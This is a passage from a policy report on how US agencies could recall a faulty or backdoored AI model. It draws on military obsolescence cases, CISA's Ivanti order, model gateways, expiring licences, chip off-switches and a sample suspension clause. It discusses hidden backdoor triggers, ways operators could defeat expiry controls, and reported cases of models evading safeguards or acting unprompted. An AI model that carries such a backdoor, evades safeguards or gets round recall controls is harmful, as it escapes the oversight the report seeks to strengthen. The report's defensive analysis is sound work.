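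The Navy's main reason was that older applications depended on XP. Bekker (2015), drawing on Navy documents, adds that ships at sea could not take their networks out of service for long maintenance, and that delays to a large network contract had held up some of the work on shore. Hackett argued that letting support lapse, or rushing in a new operating system that might fail, would have been more dangerous than paying for continued support. That seems right when a supplier is willing to repair the product. The mistake was to leave so many applications tied to XP when its end date had been public for years.

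Paid support would help less with a language model than it did with Windows XP, because a developer can rarely patch a model's weights the way Microsoft patched XP. An agency that paid to keep an old model would mostly get hosting, technical help and perhaps filters on certain requests. Those might be enough if the model were merely out of date, but not if someone had planted a backdoor in it.

Extensions can also encourage customers to wait. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, then extended its security update programme for consumers to October 12, 2027, according to WTOP's *What the deadline extension for Windows 10 means* (2026). Customers who had rushed to replace their computers by the earlier date gained little by doing so.

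The Marine Corps was stricter about the same change. Its *Marine Corps Enterprise Network (MCEN) Microsoft Windows 11 Migration Update* allowed no waivers for Windows computers that connect to Department networks. The Corps had already bought the hardware it needed, which made the rule practical to enforce, and had shipped more than 118,000 laptops. The rule was probably only part of the reason for the progress, since general-purpose laptops are easier to replace than a ship's specialised systems.

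### Floppy disks in nuclear command

Until June 2019 the Air Force used 8-inch floppy disks in the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to US nuclear forces. It then replaced them with solid-state storage (Insinna, *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*). GAO had reported in 2016 that the Defense Department planned to update the storage by the end of fiscal 2017, so the change came more than a year and a half late.

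The engineers replaced only the storage. PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks* reported that the IBM Series/1 computer, a 1970s design, would probably remain for some time. A storage device only has to save data and return it unchanged, so engineers can test a new one completely and install it without altering the rest of the machine. A language model does many loosely defined jobs, and no test covers them all.

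The system's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, defended its age on security grounds: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address" (The Washington Times, 2019). Isolation keeps most attackers away from an old computer. It protects an AI model less well, because any backdoor is already in the weights, and an ordinary document that staff load onto the network could contain its trigger.

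### The F-35's logistics software

Squadrons that fly the F-35 fighter use the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to track parts, plan maintenance and prepare missions. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, built the software. Maintenance staff complained for years about missing and incorrect records. In March 2020 GAO reported that one Air Force unit estimated it was spending more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and manual workarounds.

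The Department announced in January 2020 that it would replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) and planned to finish by the end of 2022. Congress then cut ODIN's development money, and the programme slowed. In 2025 squadrons still relied on ALIS while the programme moved ALIS's functions to ODIN in stages.

The Department could not turn ALIS off without a replacement. Mechanics need each aircraft's maintenance records to know whether it is safe to fly, so any replacement has to take over those records accurately while the fleet keeps operating. The hours lost to workarounds gave everyone a reason to want ODIN, but building it still required money and engineers. An AI model embedded in a logistics system would be easier to replace than the whole of ALIS if the records and rules were stored outside the model.

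#### Who holds the technical data

The Department also depends on contractors to keep the F-35 flying. It expects to spend about $1.7 trillion on nearly 2,500 F-35s, mostly to operate, maintain and repair them. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) found that the Department wanted to transfer more maintenance from contractors to the government but had no plan to do so.

Missing technical data is one of the obstacles GAO has identified. A military mechanic who lacks the repair instructions for a component has to ask the contractor or send it away. Without rights to the data, the Department also cannot give the work to a competitor. It could have negotiated for more of these rights when it chose the aircraft and companies were still competing, but now it has to negotiate with the only seller.

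The results have been poor. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, while support costs rose. The programme office estimates it needs $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal 2031, according to Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). About $2.2 billion of that is for a new strategy to improve readiness, and the rest is to cover the gap between the services' budgets and the aircraft's needs. Shortages of spare parts and other maintenance problems contributed to the decline in availability, so data rights explain only some of it.

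An agency can repeat this mistake with an AI system even if it doesn't ask to own the model. To change models, it needs the surrounding material, including the prompts, fine-tuning examples, test questions and logs. If the integrator owns these, a competitor has to recreate them, much as an engineer without drawings has to study the old part.

### What GAO found in 2025

In July 2025 GAO identified 11 federal computer systems as most in need of modernisation. Eight used outdated programming languages, seven had known security weaknesses and four relied on hardware or software that no supplier supported. Agencies kept using the systems because they did essential work. According to GAO, the government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and about 80% of that typically goes to running and maintaining existing systems.

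A known weakness is therefore not enough to get an old system out of government service. This is discouraging for a developer that hopes a written warning will lead to a recall. Most of these systems are much larger than a model, though, and decades of undocumented changes make them unusually hard to replace.

GAO published a related review of modular open designs in January 2025. These designs divide a system into parts that connect through published interfaces, so the government can replace one part, or its supplier, without rebuilding the others. Since 2019, US law has required major weapons programmes to use this approach where practicable. Of the 20 programmes GAO examined, 14 reported using it to at least some extent. Others cited the added cost and time of the design work.

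None of the 20 programmes had formally compared the costs and benefits of a modular design. The military is therefore relying on a fairly strong engineering argument, with little evidence of how much time or money modular design has saved. GAO also found gaps in the programmes' planning. A programme may publish its interfaces and still be unable to use another supplier's part, for instance if it never secured the data or paid for the tests.

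### How a support contract can reward the old version

A contractor may have good technical reasons for keeping an old version. Its contract can add financial ones, even if nobody intended this.

Some contracts reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee. If five engineers maintain workarounds for an old model, the government pays for all five. Replacing the model might make three of them unnecessary, and the contractor would lose that work.

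Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor receives the same amount whatever it spends, so it can make more money by postponing an expensive test programme until the next contract, when it can charge for the work separately. But if a newer model costs half as much to run and the contractor keeps the saving, it will want to switch.

Performance contracts pay for results, such as the share of time a system is available. Suppose an integrator receives $10 million a year to run an intelligence tool, plus a $1 million bonus if the tool is available at least 98% of the time. Replacing the model would take the tool offline for 10 days and cost the integrator $600,000 in testing. Availability would fall to 97.3% (355 of 365 days), so the integrator would also lose the bonus, for a total loss of $1.6 million. If it keeps a faulty model that answers every request, it collects the full $11 million.

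That contract measures whether the tool is running but not whether its answers are sound. The F-35 programme has also had difficulty choosing what to reward. GAO examined the fees that encouraged contractors to keep the aircraft fully mission capable between 2020 and 2023, and recommended that future incentives do more to produce the performance the Department wants.

Government budgeting can also make it easier to keep the old version than to replace it. Agencies usually pay for support from an annual operating budget. A major replacement may need development or procurement money, and the military starts planning those requests about two years before it can spend the funds. If Congress has not passed a new budget, temporary funding generally keeps existing work going but does not allow new programmes to start. An office that learns of a fault in October could easily have money to run the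 old model but none to replace it.

Staff shortages have a similar effect. MeriTalk's *DISA Adds 12-Month Extension to SWAM Contract* reported that the Defense Information Systems Agency extended a Pentagon software-management contract by 12 months because it had too few people to finish planning the next one. The contractor manages licences for about 2,500 products from roughly 1,300 software makers. An extension was probably the only sensible choice by then, since a lapse could have left offices without patches, but it also kept the existing contractor in place without a competition.

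### Where an AI model differs from a spare part

An administrator can copy a new model to a hundred servers in a day, without the manufacturing and installation that are among the slowest stages of many hardware replacements. If the new model fails, the administrator can restore the old one just as quickly, unless the old one is under recall.

The advantage shrinks if the new model needs different chips. Adding computing power to an isolated network means buying equipment and getting it into a secure building. The F-35 shows how dependence on new hardware can delay software. Its Technology Refresh 3 upgrade combines new computers with new software, and later improvements to the aircraft cannot work without it. The upgrade was due in April 2023 and slipped to 2026, according to *F-35 Fighter Program Faces Further Delays*, from the National Guard Association of the United States. It was the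 main reason all 110 F-35s that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

Models also improve much faster than most military equipment. A replacement for a two-year-old model will usually be more capable and may cost less, so users have something to gain. Windows 7, by contrast, did little to help Navy crews run an application written for XP. But fast improvement means frequent retirement. An office can treat replacing a radar component once in 15 years as an exceptional project, but replacing a model every year requires permanent staff, tests and money.

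Replacing a model involves much the same administrative obstacles as replacing a part. A new model needs security approval, just as a new part needs qualification. In both cases, the office needs rights to the surrounding material and the right kind of funding, and it depends on an integrator whose contract may reward leaving the system unchanged. The defence record is therefore a better guide to these administrative delays than to how long the engineering will take.

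The largest limitation of the defence record is that obsolescence rules aim to keep equipment working. A last purchase, extended support and the repair of old parts all prolong the use of existing equipment. These measures suit an ordinary retirement, when the old model is safe. In a recall, someone must be able to order the agency to stop using a model that still appears to work, as the military sometimes does when it grounds aircraft.

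### The grounding of the V-22

The V-22 Osprey, made by Bell and Boeing, takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. On November 29, 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. On December 6, Naval Air Systems Command grounded all of the US military's roughly 400 Ospreys because early evidence pointed to a mechanical failure. The command is responsible for certifying that the Osprey is safe to fly, so it could act without waiting for the manufacturers to agree or for investigators to finish.

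The grounding lasted 93 days. The Navy had been using Ospreys to carry people and supplies to aircraft carriers, and it went back to the C-2 Greyhound, an older aircraft it was about to retire. It could do this only because it still had working Greyhounds and crews trained to fly them.

On March 8, 2024, the command allowed flights to resume. Officials said they knew which component had failed and how, but not yet why. They introduced more frequent inspections and new procedures, and required crews to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable landing site. The services retrained their crews before returning to normal missions in stages.

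Air Force investigators reported in August that a gear in one of the aircraft's gearboxes had broken apart. They also faulted the crew for continuing to fly after repeated warnings. In November 2024 another Osprey had a similar gear failure and landed safely. The services paused flights again in December, then resumed them with tighter limits on aircraft with newer gearboxes, which were more likely to have an undiscovered flaw in the metal.

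The case supports stopping quickly on incomplete evidence, and also shows the risk of returning to service before anyone knows the underlying cause. The March restrictions were reasonable for a gearbox, because a failing gear often sheds metal that sensors can detect and the crew can then land at a nearby runway, but a planted backdoor may give no such warning.

An AI recall would also lack a single authority like Naval Air Systems Command. The official who granted an authority to operate can revoke it for one system, but the same faulty model might run in twenty systems under twenty officials. When the defence secretary ordered the Department to remove Claude, the Air Force still took almost three months to issue its own instructions.

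## Technical and contract designs that make removal faster

An agency can do much of the work of removing a model before anyone finds a fault in it. During Claude's removal, the Defense Department had to search for uses, test substitutes and get them approved after the order had gone out. This would have taken less work if the department had already known where it was using Claude and had a second model ready. Companies already sell some of the technology for this, while the rest exists only in research proposals. Contracts matter too, because the ability to switch models quickly achieves little if nobody has a duty to use it.

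### Gateways and standard interfaces

A model gateway is software that sits between an agency's applications and its models. An application sends its request to "the summarising model", and the gateway looks up which model currently does that job. To withdraw a model, an administrator changes one entry and blocks the faulty version, and the next request goes to the replacement. An agency with a gateway would therefore avoid many of the program edits that Kim found when applications moved off retired models. Administrators can also use the gateway's log to see which applications have been calling the faulty version.

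The agency has to secure, approve and run this extra software. Every prompt passes through it, which makes it attractive to spies. If it breaks, every application loses its model at once, so the agency needs a spare.

Gateways most often fail because some applications go around them. A contractor may have given its product a direct connection to a model, or a programmer may have left an old access key in a test program. Administrators can block direct connections from the agency's own network, but not from an integrator's data centre. A gateway also changes only where a request goes, so the new model receives a prompt written for the old one.

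The Defense Department's GenAI.mil platform makes it faster to replace a model for some uses. Staff can choose among Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so if one had a fault they could use another the same day. But an official told Vincent in September that the platform had no API access, meaning that other programs could not send it requests. The platform can therefore help people who type their own questions, but not automated workflows, which are harder to move.

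Standard interfaces, the agreed formats in which one piece of software sends requests to another, reduce the work of connecting a new model. The January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, orders programme managers to enforce modular designs when they buy AI. The interfaces and documentation must be good enough for another company to connect its product "without prime contractor support". During a recall, an agency with such a system would not have to wait for its prime contractor or pay whatever that contractor asked.

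The integrator has to write and maintain those documents, and the agency may have to give up features that only one model offers. Two models can also accept the same format but behave differently, as Infineon's engineers found when Qwen skipped the datasheets it was supposed to read. The strategy includes no test of whether an interface is good enough. The most convincing test would be for another company to connect a different model and run it on real tasks.

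### Test sets that the agency owns

An agency can start testing a substitute on the first day of a recall if it already has a test set, meaning realistic tasks with answers its own experts have approved. In the memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies to use data they have defined in any independent test of an AI system. Under the memo, the test data should be as close as possible to the data the system handles in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. A vendor that could see the test data could tune its model to pass.

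GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of the agency's AI contract clause, would have let the government run automated tests on a live system at any time and required the contractor to supply the testing tools.

Writing the tests takes expert time. If two reviewers each spend 10 minutes on each of 1,000 cases, they need about 333 hours in total, or about eight working weeks for one person. Classified work also requires reviewers with the right clearance. The agency has to keep adding cases as its work changes. After a recall, it should also add cases that would have exposed the fault, in case the substitute shares it.

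### A second model that is already running

Keeping a second model in use probably saves the most time, but it is also one of the most expensive designs. The agency installs the second model on the same network, gets it approved and gives it a share of the real work. If the agency later has to remove the main model, it has already finished the substitute's installation and security review, and some of its staff know how the substitute behaves.

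Approving a replacement model before a recall could avoid months of waiting. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon approved the product for unclassified work after months of security testing. An agency that began the same process on the day of a recall would spend those months with a faulty model or none.

The agency has to pay for a second contract and maintain two sets of prompts. On an isolated network it also needs computing power for both models, though not necessarily twice as much. Suppose a system needs 40 chips at its busiest, and the second model handles 10% of the work on another four. When the agency withdraws the main model, it can load the second one onto the 40 freed chips, as long as both models run on the same type of chip.

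A second model is little help if it has the same fault as the main one, perhaps because it was trained on the main model's output. The agency should choose a second model from a different developer and check which models are inside any product that contains it. It should also keep using the second model for real work, because an approved but unused model can fall behind on updates, and its prompts may stop working without anyone noticing.

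### Switching drills

In a switching drill, an agency turns off its main model on a chosen day and works with the fallback for a few hours. The drill can expose an application that bypasses the gateway, an error that looks like a normal answer, or an administrator who lacks permission to make the change. The agency also gets a measured removal time, which is better evidence than a contractor's estimate.

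Work may be slower or worse during the drill, so an agency should begin with a low-stakes office and later include military systems during exercises. Commanders will be tempted to exempt their busiest systems, which are most likely to cause trouble in a real recall. A drill can also give false confidence if staff have weeks to prepare.

The Department's January strategy does not require drills, but its target of deploying new models within 30 days of public release could provide some of the same practice. An office that changes versions every few months will know who approves the change and how to test it. Most of those changes would probably be between versions from the same developer, though, so the office would learn less about moving to a competitor's model.

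### Versions that expire

A copy of a model on an isolated network normally keeps running until someone stops it. An expiring copy stops working on its own, because the software that runs it checks for a valid licence and blocks the model from running once the licence has expired. Expiry is most useful for forgotten copies, such as one on a test machine or in an old backup. If an administrator restored the backup after the licence had expired, the model would not start.

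*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains why an expiring licence works where a remote "stop" command may not. The owner of an isolated computer controls what information reaches it and can block the command. But when the licence expires, blocking messages does not get them a new one, so refusing to renew the licence is the only reliable way to switch the computer off remotely.

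Microsoft already sells AI software, including a program that reads invoices, in "disconnected containers" that customers can run without an internet connection. The customer first connects to download a licence file with an expiry date, and the container will not run after that date. The file also acts as a key that decrypts parts of the software, according to Microsoft, so deleting the date check would not be enough to run the container without a licence. Customers decide when to install updates. They must buy the containers through the public cloud but can then move them to a sovereign cloud, which Microsoft reserves for particular governments or countries.

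These containers do narrower jobs than Claude or GPT, but the same method should work with a larger file of weights. An expiring system can also stop by accident. Microsoft warns that an existing licence file may not work after an update, and recommends downloading a new one each time. If an administrator carried only the update into an isolated network, the software might not start.

The length of the licence determines how much expiry helps in a recall. Microsoft charges in advance for a year of disconnected use, except for one-month trials that customers can renew twice. A year-long licence suits a customer that wants uninterrupted service but could leave a dangerous model running for most of that year. Shorter licences stop the model sooner, but they need renewing more often, so a missed renewal is more likely. The figures below assume that the developer discovers the fault at a random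 point in the licence period and that 1% of renewals fail to arrive on time.

| Licence length | Average wait until expiry | Longest wait | Chance of at least one missed renewal in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 1% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | About 11% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | About 41% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | About 97% |

An agency can reduce the risk of missed renewals by renewing early. If it renews a 30-day licence every two weeks, it has about two weeks to fix a failed delivery. Even so, expiry is too slow to be the main response to a planted backdoor. It works better as a backup that disables any copies administrators missed when they shut down the ones they knew about.

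Software expiry also depends on the customer's honesty, because people who control a computer can set back its clock or try to copy the weights after the software has decrypted them. That is a small problem if expiry is meant for agencies that forget to remove a model, but a serious one if an agency wants to keep a model that its developer has recalled.

### Off-switches built into chips

Some researchers want to put the licence check in the hardware, where it would be harder to bypass. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a cryptographic key unlocks a fixed amount of computing. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that the licence could arrive on physical media, so a courier could carry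 it to an isolated network.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some operation that the chip cannot work without. A block would do the following:

1. It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever issues licences.
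3. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. It subtracts one for each operation and stops working at zero.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a chip many AI companies use, so the hardware itself need not cost much.

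The licensing system would be harder to protect. Anyone who stole the secret key could issue unlimited licences, and if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key. If the network failed, licences that last for days would allow time to send new ones by satellite or on a storage device. But because the allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, a ship that lost power for a minute would need new licences before its AI worked again.

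Nobody has yet built such a switch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The group that includes Petrie's design "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began in January 2027, the switch would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Existing H100 chips already count their operations, and a simpler licence system could use those counters, but they were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering.

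Petrie's switch would also stop too much because it controls the chip. An agency that lost its licence because of one faulty model could not run the fallback on the same hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a system that would require licences only for certain actions and could leave a basic set of safe ones permanently available. To enforce a recall, such a chip would have to recognise the faulty version even after someone had fine-tuned or compressed it, which is much harder than counting operations.

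Researchers designed these switches mainly for stolen chips and for enforcing regulations or treaties, where the chips' owner may be an opponent. An agency that cooperates with a recall can use software expiry instead, while one that would defy a recall is unlikely to buy chips that someone else can disable.

### Agreeing in advance what happens after a fault

A contract can save time during a recall by defining in advance which faults count as serious, so the parties have less to argue about. The list might include a hidden trigger that testers can reproduce, an action the model took without permission, or an error rate above a fixed limit on the agency's own test set. But the parties have to negotiate the list, and because nobody can foresee every fault, it also needs a general category for similarly serious dangers.

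M-25-22 encourages agencies to decide when they would stop using an AI system, for reasons such as changes in cost, agency needs, vendors' proposed requirements, or performance. It does not mention a security fault in a model that still performs well, so an agency worried about backdoors would have to add that itself.

The contract should also give the developer a deadline for reporting a fault. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour in the model. They would also have to tell the Department about past cases in which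 a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting, and confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

The bill would greatly improve on the present arrangement, in which the Department may hear of a fault only if the developer chooses to tell it. But the seven days start when the developer discovers that the problem is material, and it could spend weeks deciding whether strange test results meet that standard. A contract could prevent this delay by starting the seven days when the developer first has good reason to suspect a grave fault, though this would cause some false alarms.

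GSA's drafts contain a narrower duty. The March draft gave contractors seven days to report a change to the service that weakened its safety limits or made its answers worse. Discovering a backdoor that had been in the model since delivery might not trigger the notice, because the backdoor is not a change. Neither draft is binding, but both are useful examples for anyone writing a recall clause.

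The customer can still ignore a warning. The March draft allowed the government to suspend use of an AI system until the contractor had fixed its performance, but did not require it to. A stronger contract would require the agency to stop using the faulty version within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. It would need an exception for cases where stopping would endanger lives, and a named official should have to sign for each exception. Otherwise any office could decide that its work was too important to interrupt.

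### End dates, transition help and portable data

A contract can speed up removal by stating when support ends, but only if that date holds. The contract can rule out automatic extensions, so that any extension requires a new decision, a reason and a plan for leaving. This might have helped the Navy, which was still paying for Windows XP more than a year after Microsoft ended ordinary support. But a rigid date can force an agency to abandon a sound model before its replacement is ready.

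M-25-22, by contrast, could slow removal. It tells agencies to make sure that the components they need to operate and monitor an AI system remain available "for as long as it may be necessary". The requirement sensibly protects agencies against a vendor that wants to force an expensive upgrade, but a contract should make clear that it does not apply to a version under recall.

Notice periods need a similar exception. The March draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a new major version, or 15 with a minor one, before removing the old model. According to Alston & Bird, a law firm, the June version required 30 days' written notice before a contractor replaced a language model. These terms give an agency time to test the new model during an ordinary retirement, but in a recall, a contractor might hold back a repaired model for a month to comply.

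The agency will also need the old supplier's engineers for a while, and they will be easier to get if the contract has already set the price. For example, setting aside 3% of a $24 million contract for transition help would provide $720,000, enough for 2,400 hours at $300 an hour. A developer that had to pay all the costs of a recall would have a reason to delay declaring a fault, and an agency that had to pay them all would have a reason to doubt the warning. A fund that exists from the start reduces both problems, although it will not cover a large rebuild.

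GSA's drafts addressed the cost of removal in only one situation. A contractor would pay reasonable decommissioning costs if the government ended the contract because the model broke rules on political neutrality. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version added a written warning and a chance to fix the problem before termination. A similar rule for safety faults could be more lenient toward a company that promptly reports a fault than toward one that hides it.

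If an agency can move its data and prompts to another system, the next supplier can start from the agency's existing work. Under the March draft, the government would own its prompts, its outputs and any model that the contractor fine-tuned for it. The contractor would have to supply tools for exporting the data in open formats such as JSON, with enough information about the data's structure for another system to rebuild it. The agency should regularly export the data and load it into another system, because an untested export may be incomplete.

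The June version protected more of the contractor's property. Contractors would keep "Background Data", which includes reference material and knowledge bases they owned before the contract. An integrator has a fair claim to material it paid to create, but if its product relied on that material to answer questions, an agency that took its own prompts to a competitor could still get worse answers.

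### Passing the terms down to integrators

A recall clause between an agency and its prime contractor does not bind the developer, the cloud company or a smaller integrator unless their own contracts repeat it. GSA's June draft had a separate version of the clause for each of four roles: developing the model, hosting it, adapting it to a particular job and delivering the finished product. A company could have more than one role.

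Contractors objected that the draft made them responsible for things they could not control. Will reported that Palantir told GSA it was "irrational" to hold a platform company to the rules for another company's model. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, said that most contractors integrate or use language models and cannot answer for how the models' providers behave. Nvidia said that a company that publishes open weights may never handle government data or have any relationship with the agency, so it could not carry out the duties that the draft passed down to it.

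A recall clause can avoid most of the first objection by giving each company a duty it can perform. The developer issues the warning and identifies the faulty version. The hosting company shuts down the copies on its servers. The integrator lists the systems that use the model and stops its own product from sending the model requests. Palantir, for example, could do this even if it cannot inspect how another company trained the model.

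Nvidia's objection is harder to answer because an agency that downloads open weights may have no contract through which to require a warning. The agency or its integrator would have to watch for public reports of faults and decide when to act, but no supplier could take the model away. In a July letter, more than 230 companies similarly argued that open models help users avoid lock-in.

### Two policies against lock-in

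OMB memo M-25-22 and the Defense Department's 2026 policy are both meant to prevent dependence on one supplier. OMB relies mainly on contract terms that make it easier to leave a supplier, while the Department is bringing several suppliers onto its networks at once.

| | OMB's M-25-22 | The Defense Department's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | AI that federal agencies buy, except for national-security systems and the intelligence agencies | Military AI, including classified networks |
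| Main method | Portable data and models, knowledge transfer, clear licences and prices | Several suppliers and modular designs |
| Most useful part in a recall | Agency-owned tests and encouragement to require rollback | Other models already on the network |
| Main gap | No requirement to keep a second model ready | No requirement that each system be able to use one |

The OMB memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them, so some systems may lack these protections for years. It also excludes national-security systems, including the military uses that are hardest to replace.

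In May 2026 the War Department reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Under Secretary Emil Michael later told Vincent that having several models was his "number one idea", because the leading model can change every month. He was thinking mainly of performance, but having several models would also help if the leading one turned out to be faulty.

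Some of the eight suppliers mainly provide cloud computing or chips rather than models, and a system built for one model needs new prompts and tests before it can use another. The Department also said that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in five months. If each agent works with only one model, having eight suppliers on the network will not make the agents much easier to move to another model.

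Replacing one developer can also make the government dependent on another. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, noted reports that the military was relying more broadly on OpenAI's models after the break with Anthropic. The Department could reduce this risk by adding the OMB memo's terms to its own contracts and requiring every important system to pass a drill in which it runs on a second developer's model.

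### Who should hold the switch

#### The developer

The developer is often the first to learn of a fault, and it knows which versions are affected. If it also controlled the off switch, it could stop every copy without first persuading many officials. Developer control may be the best arrangement for a tax office that uses a model to summarise letters, since staff can read the letters themselves for a few days.

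A military customer has good reasons to refuse such a switch. A company could use it in a dispute over money or policy, which is what the Defense Department feared when it accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". Michael has argued that one company cannot control the military's rules. Even if the developer never abused its power, an enemy could steal the key, bribe an employee or send a false shutdown order on the first day of a war. A model that needs regular renewals could also stop working because a cable had been cut. In a crisis, the switch might cause more harm than the fault it was meant to contain.

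#### The customer

At least in Claude's case, the government and its partners already control the off switch on classified networks. They know which operations are under way and can choose a safe moment to stop the model. An enemy would have to get inside the government's own network to misuse the switch.

The main objection to a faster way of removing a model is that the customer may never use it. An official who shuts down a popular tool will be blamed for the lost work, but may never hear of the fault again if the tool keeps running. If the fault is a planted backdoor, each day without an incident can also look like evidence that the developer was too cautious. Agencies have felt pressure to keep old computer systems with known security weaknesses, and they would feel the same pressure to keep a useful AI model.

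#### A divided arrangement

A contract can divide the work so that the developer declares the fault, the customer shuts the model down, and an independent body settles any dispute. The developer cannot access a military network, and the customer must either act on the warning or explain to the independent body why it hasn't. Naval Air Systems Command is a partial precedent. It is part of the Navy, but it could ground the V-22 without the agreement of the squadrons that wanted to fly it.

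An AI review body inside the Defense Department could employ staff with security clearances and reach a decision quickly, but a defense secretary could pressure it. An outside panel, perhaps with experts from the national laboratories, would be more independent but might take longer to understand the operation. Either would need people who could reproduce the fault themselves.

Expiring licences could support this arrangement. Suppose a version needs a new licence every 30 days, issued by any two of the developer, the agency and the review body. The developer could not stop the model alone, because the other two could renew the licence. The agency could shut the model down at any time but could not keep it running if the other two refused to renew. If the agency could renew the licence alone, expiry would stop forgotten copies but would not stop an agency that insisted on keeping the model.

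Letting an outside body decide disputes also raises serious objections. The faulty model may keep running until the body decides. More people would know how the fault works, so a leak could teach an attacker how to exploit it. Military leaders may also reject any outside decision that binds them during a war, arguing that elected leaders and their commanders must answer for the result.

The arrangement can meet that last objection by letting a senior official override the body briefly and on the record. This gives up some safety, since the official may be wrong. But an identifiable person would have to decide on the override, whereas an agency today may ignore a warning without ever having to make a decision. Ansari suggests a similar standard for hardware controls, which should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because preventing a determined state from tampering is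 unrealistic.

The divided arrangement seems the best of the three for military systems. It would not stop a government determined to keep a faulty model, but neither would any other arrangement that a military is likely to accept.

### A sample clause

The following clause puts the divided arrangement into a contract. The time limits are suggestions, and a lawyer would need to fit the wording to the rest of the agreement.

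> **Suspension for a grave fault**
>
> (a) A "grave fault" is a hidden trigger, an unauthorised action by the model, an error rate above the limit in Schedule A, or a similarly serious danger.
>
> (b) The Developer shall warn the Agency within 72 hours of first having good reason to suspect a grave fault, and shall identify every version that may have it.
>
> (c) The Agency shall stop using those versions within 72 hours of the warning. The official named in Schedule B may postpone this up to twice, for up to 14 days each time, by signing a statement of the reason and the safeguards for each postponement. Any further postponement requires the Review Panel's consent.
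>
> (d) If the Agency disputes the fault, the Panel shall decide within 10 days. Paragraph (c) applies until the Panel decides.
>
> (e) Only the Agency and its hosting contractor may stop a version on the Agency's systems. No notice period in this contract shall delay a stop or a replacement under this clause.
>
> (f) The Developer shall provide transition help at the prices in Schedule C.
>
> (g) The Contractor shall put equivalent duties in every subcontract to supply, host or integrate the model.

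Under this clause, an agency could keep using a suspect version for at most 34 days after the developer first had good reason to suspect the fault, unless the panel allowed more time. The 34 days consist of three for the warning, three for the stop and two postponements of 14 days each. The Defense Department would probably object most to the panel's power over further postponements. It might accept the clause for office work but insist on a higher limit, or none, for systems used in combat.

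Developers would object that "good reason to suspect" is a low threshold, and that a company that tests its models thoroughly will find more worrying results than one that barely tests them. If every warning hurt sales, the clause would put the more careful company at a disadvantage. The agency could reduce that risk by keeping early warnings confidential and agreeing not to count a prompt, honest report against the developer when awarding the next contract.

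## How long removal takes

A contract can give an agency 72 hours to stop using a faulty model, but the agency can meet that limit only if it can find every copy and manage without the model. The US government's deadlines for removing other technology it considered dangerous have ranged from two days to more than a year, and one removal that Congress started in 2020 was still under way in autumn 2026. None of these cases involved a language model, but they show that replacing a product takes much longer than stopping its use.

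### Ivanti devices

Ivanti sells equipment that lets staff connect to an office network remotely. On January 10, 2024, it disclosed two serious security flaws in the equipment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which issues compulsory security orders to civilian agencies, told them on January 19 to apply temporary protections. Some attackers found ways around these. On January 31, CISA issued *Supplemental Direction V1*, which gave agencies until the end of February 2 to disconnect every affected device.

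The deadline was short partly because few agencies were using the products, about 15 according to Federal News Network. CISA also did not require agencies to find a replacement before disconnecting. They could reconnect a device once they had reset it, installed a repaired version at no charge and replaced its passwords and keys. They had until March 1 to reset the user accounts that attackers might have stolen, so the clean-up could take about a month even though the disconnection took two days.

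Some agencies may have missed the deadline. A week later, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* told any agency that had not yet disconnected its devices to do so immediately. CISA also warned that a skilled attacker might have left software that would survive a factory reset and lie dormant.

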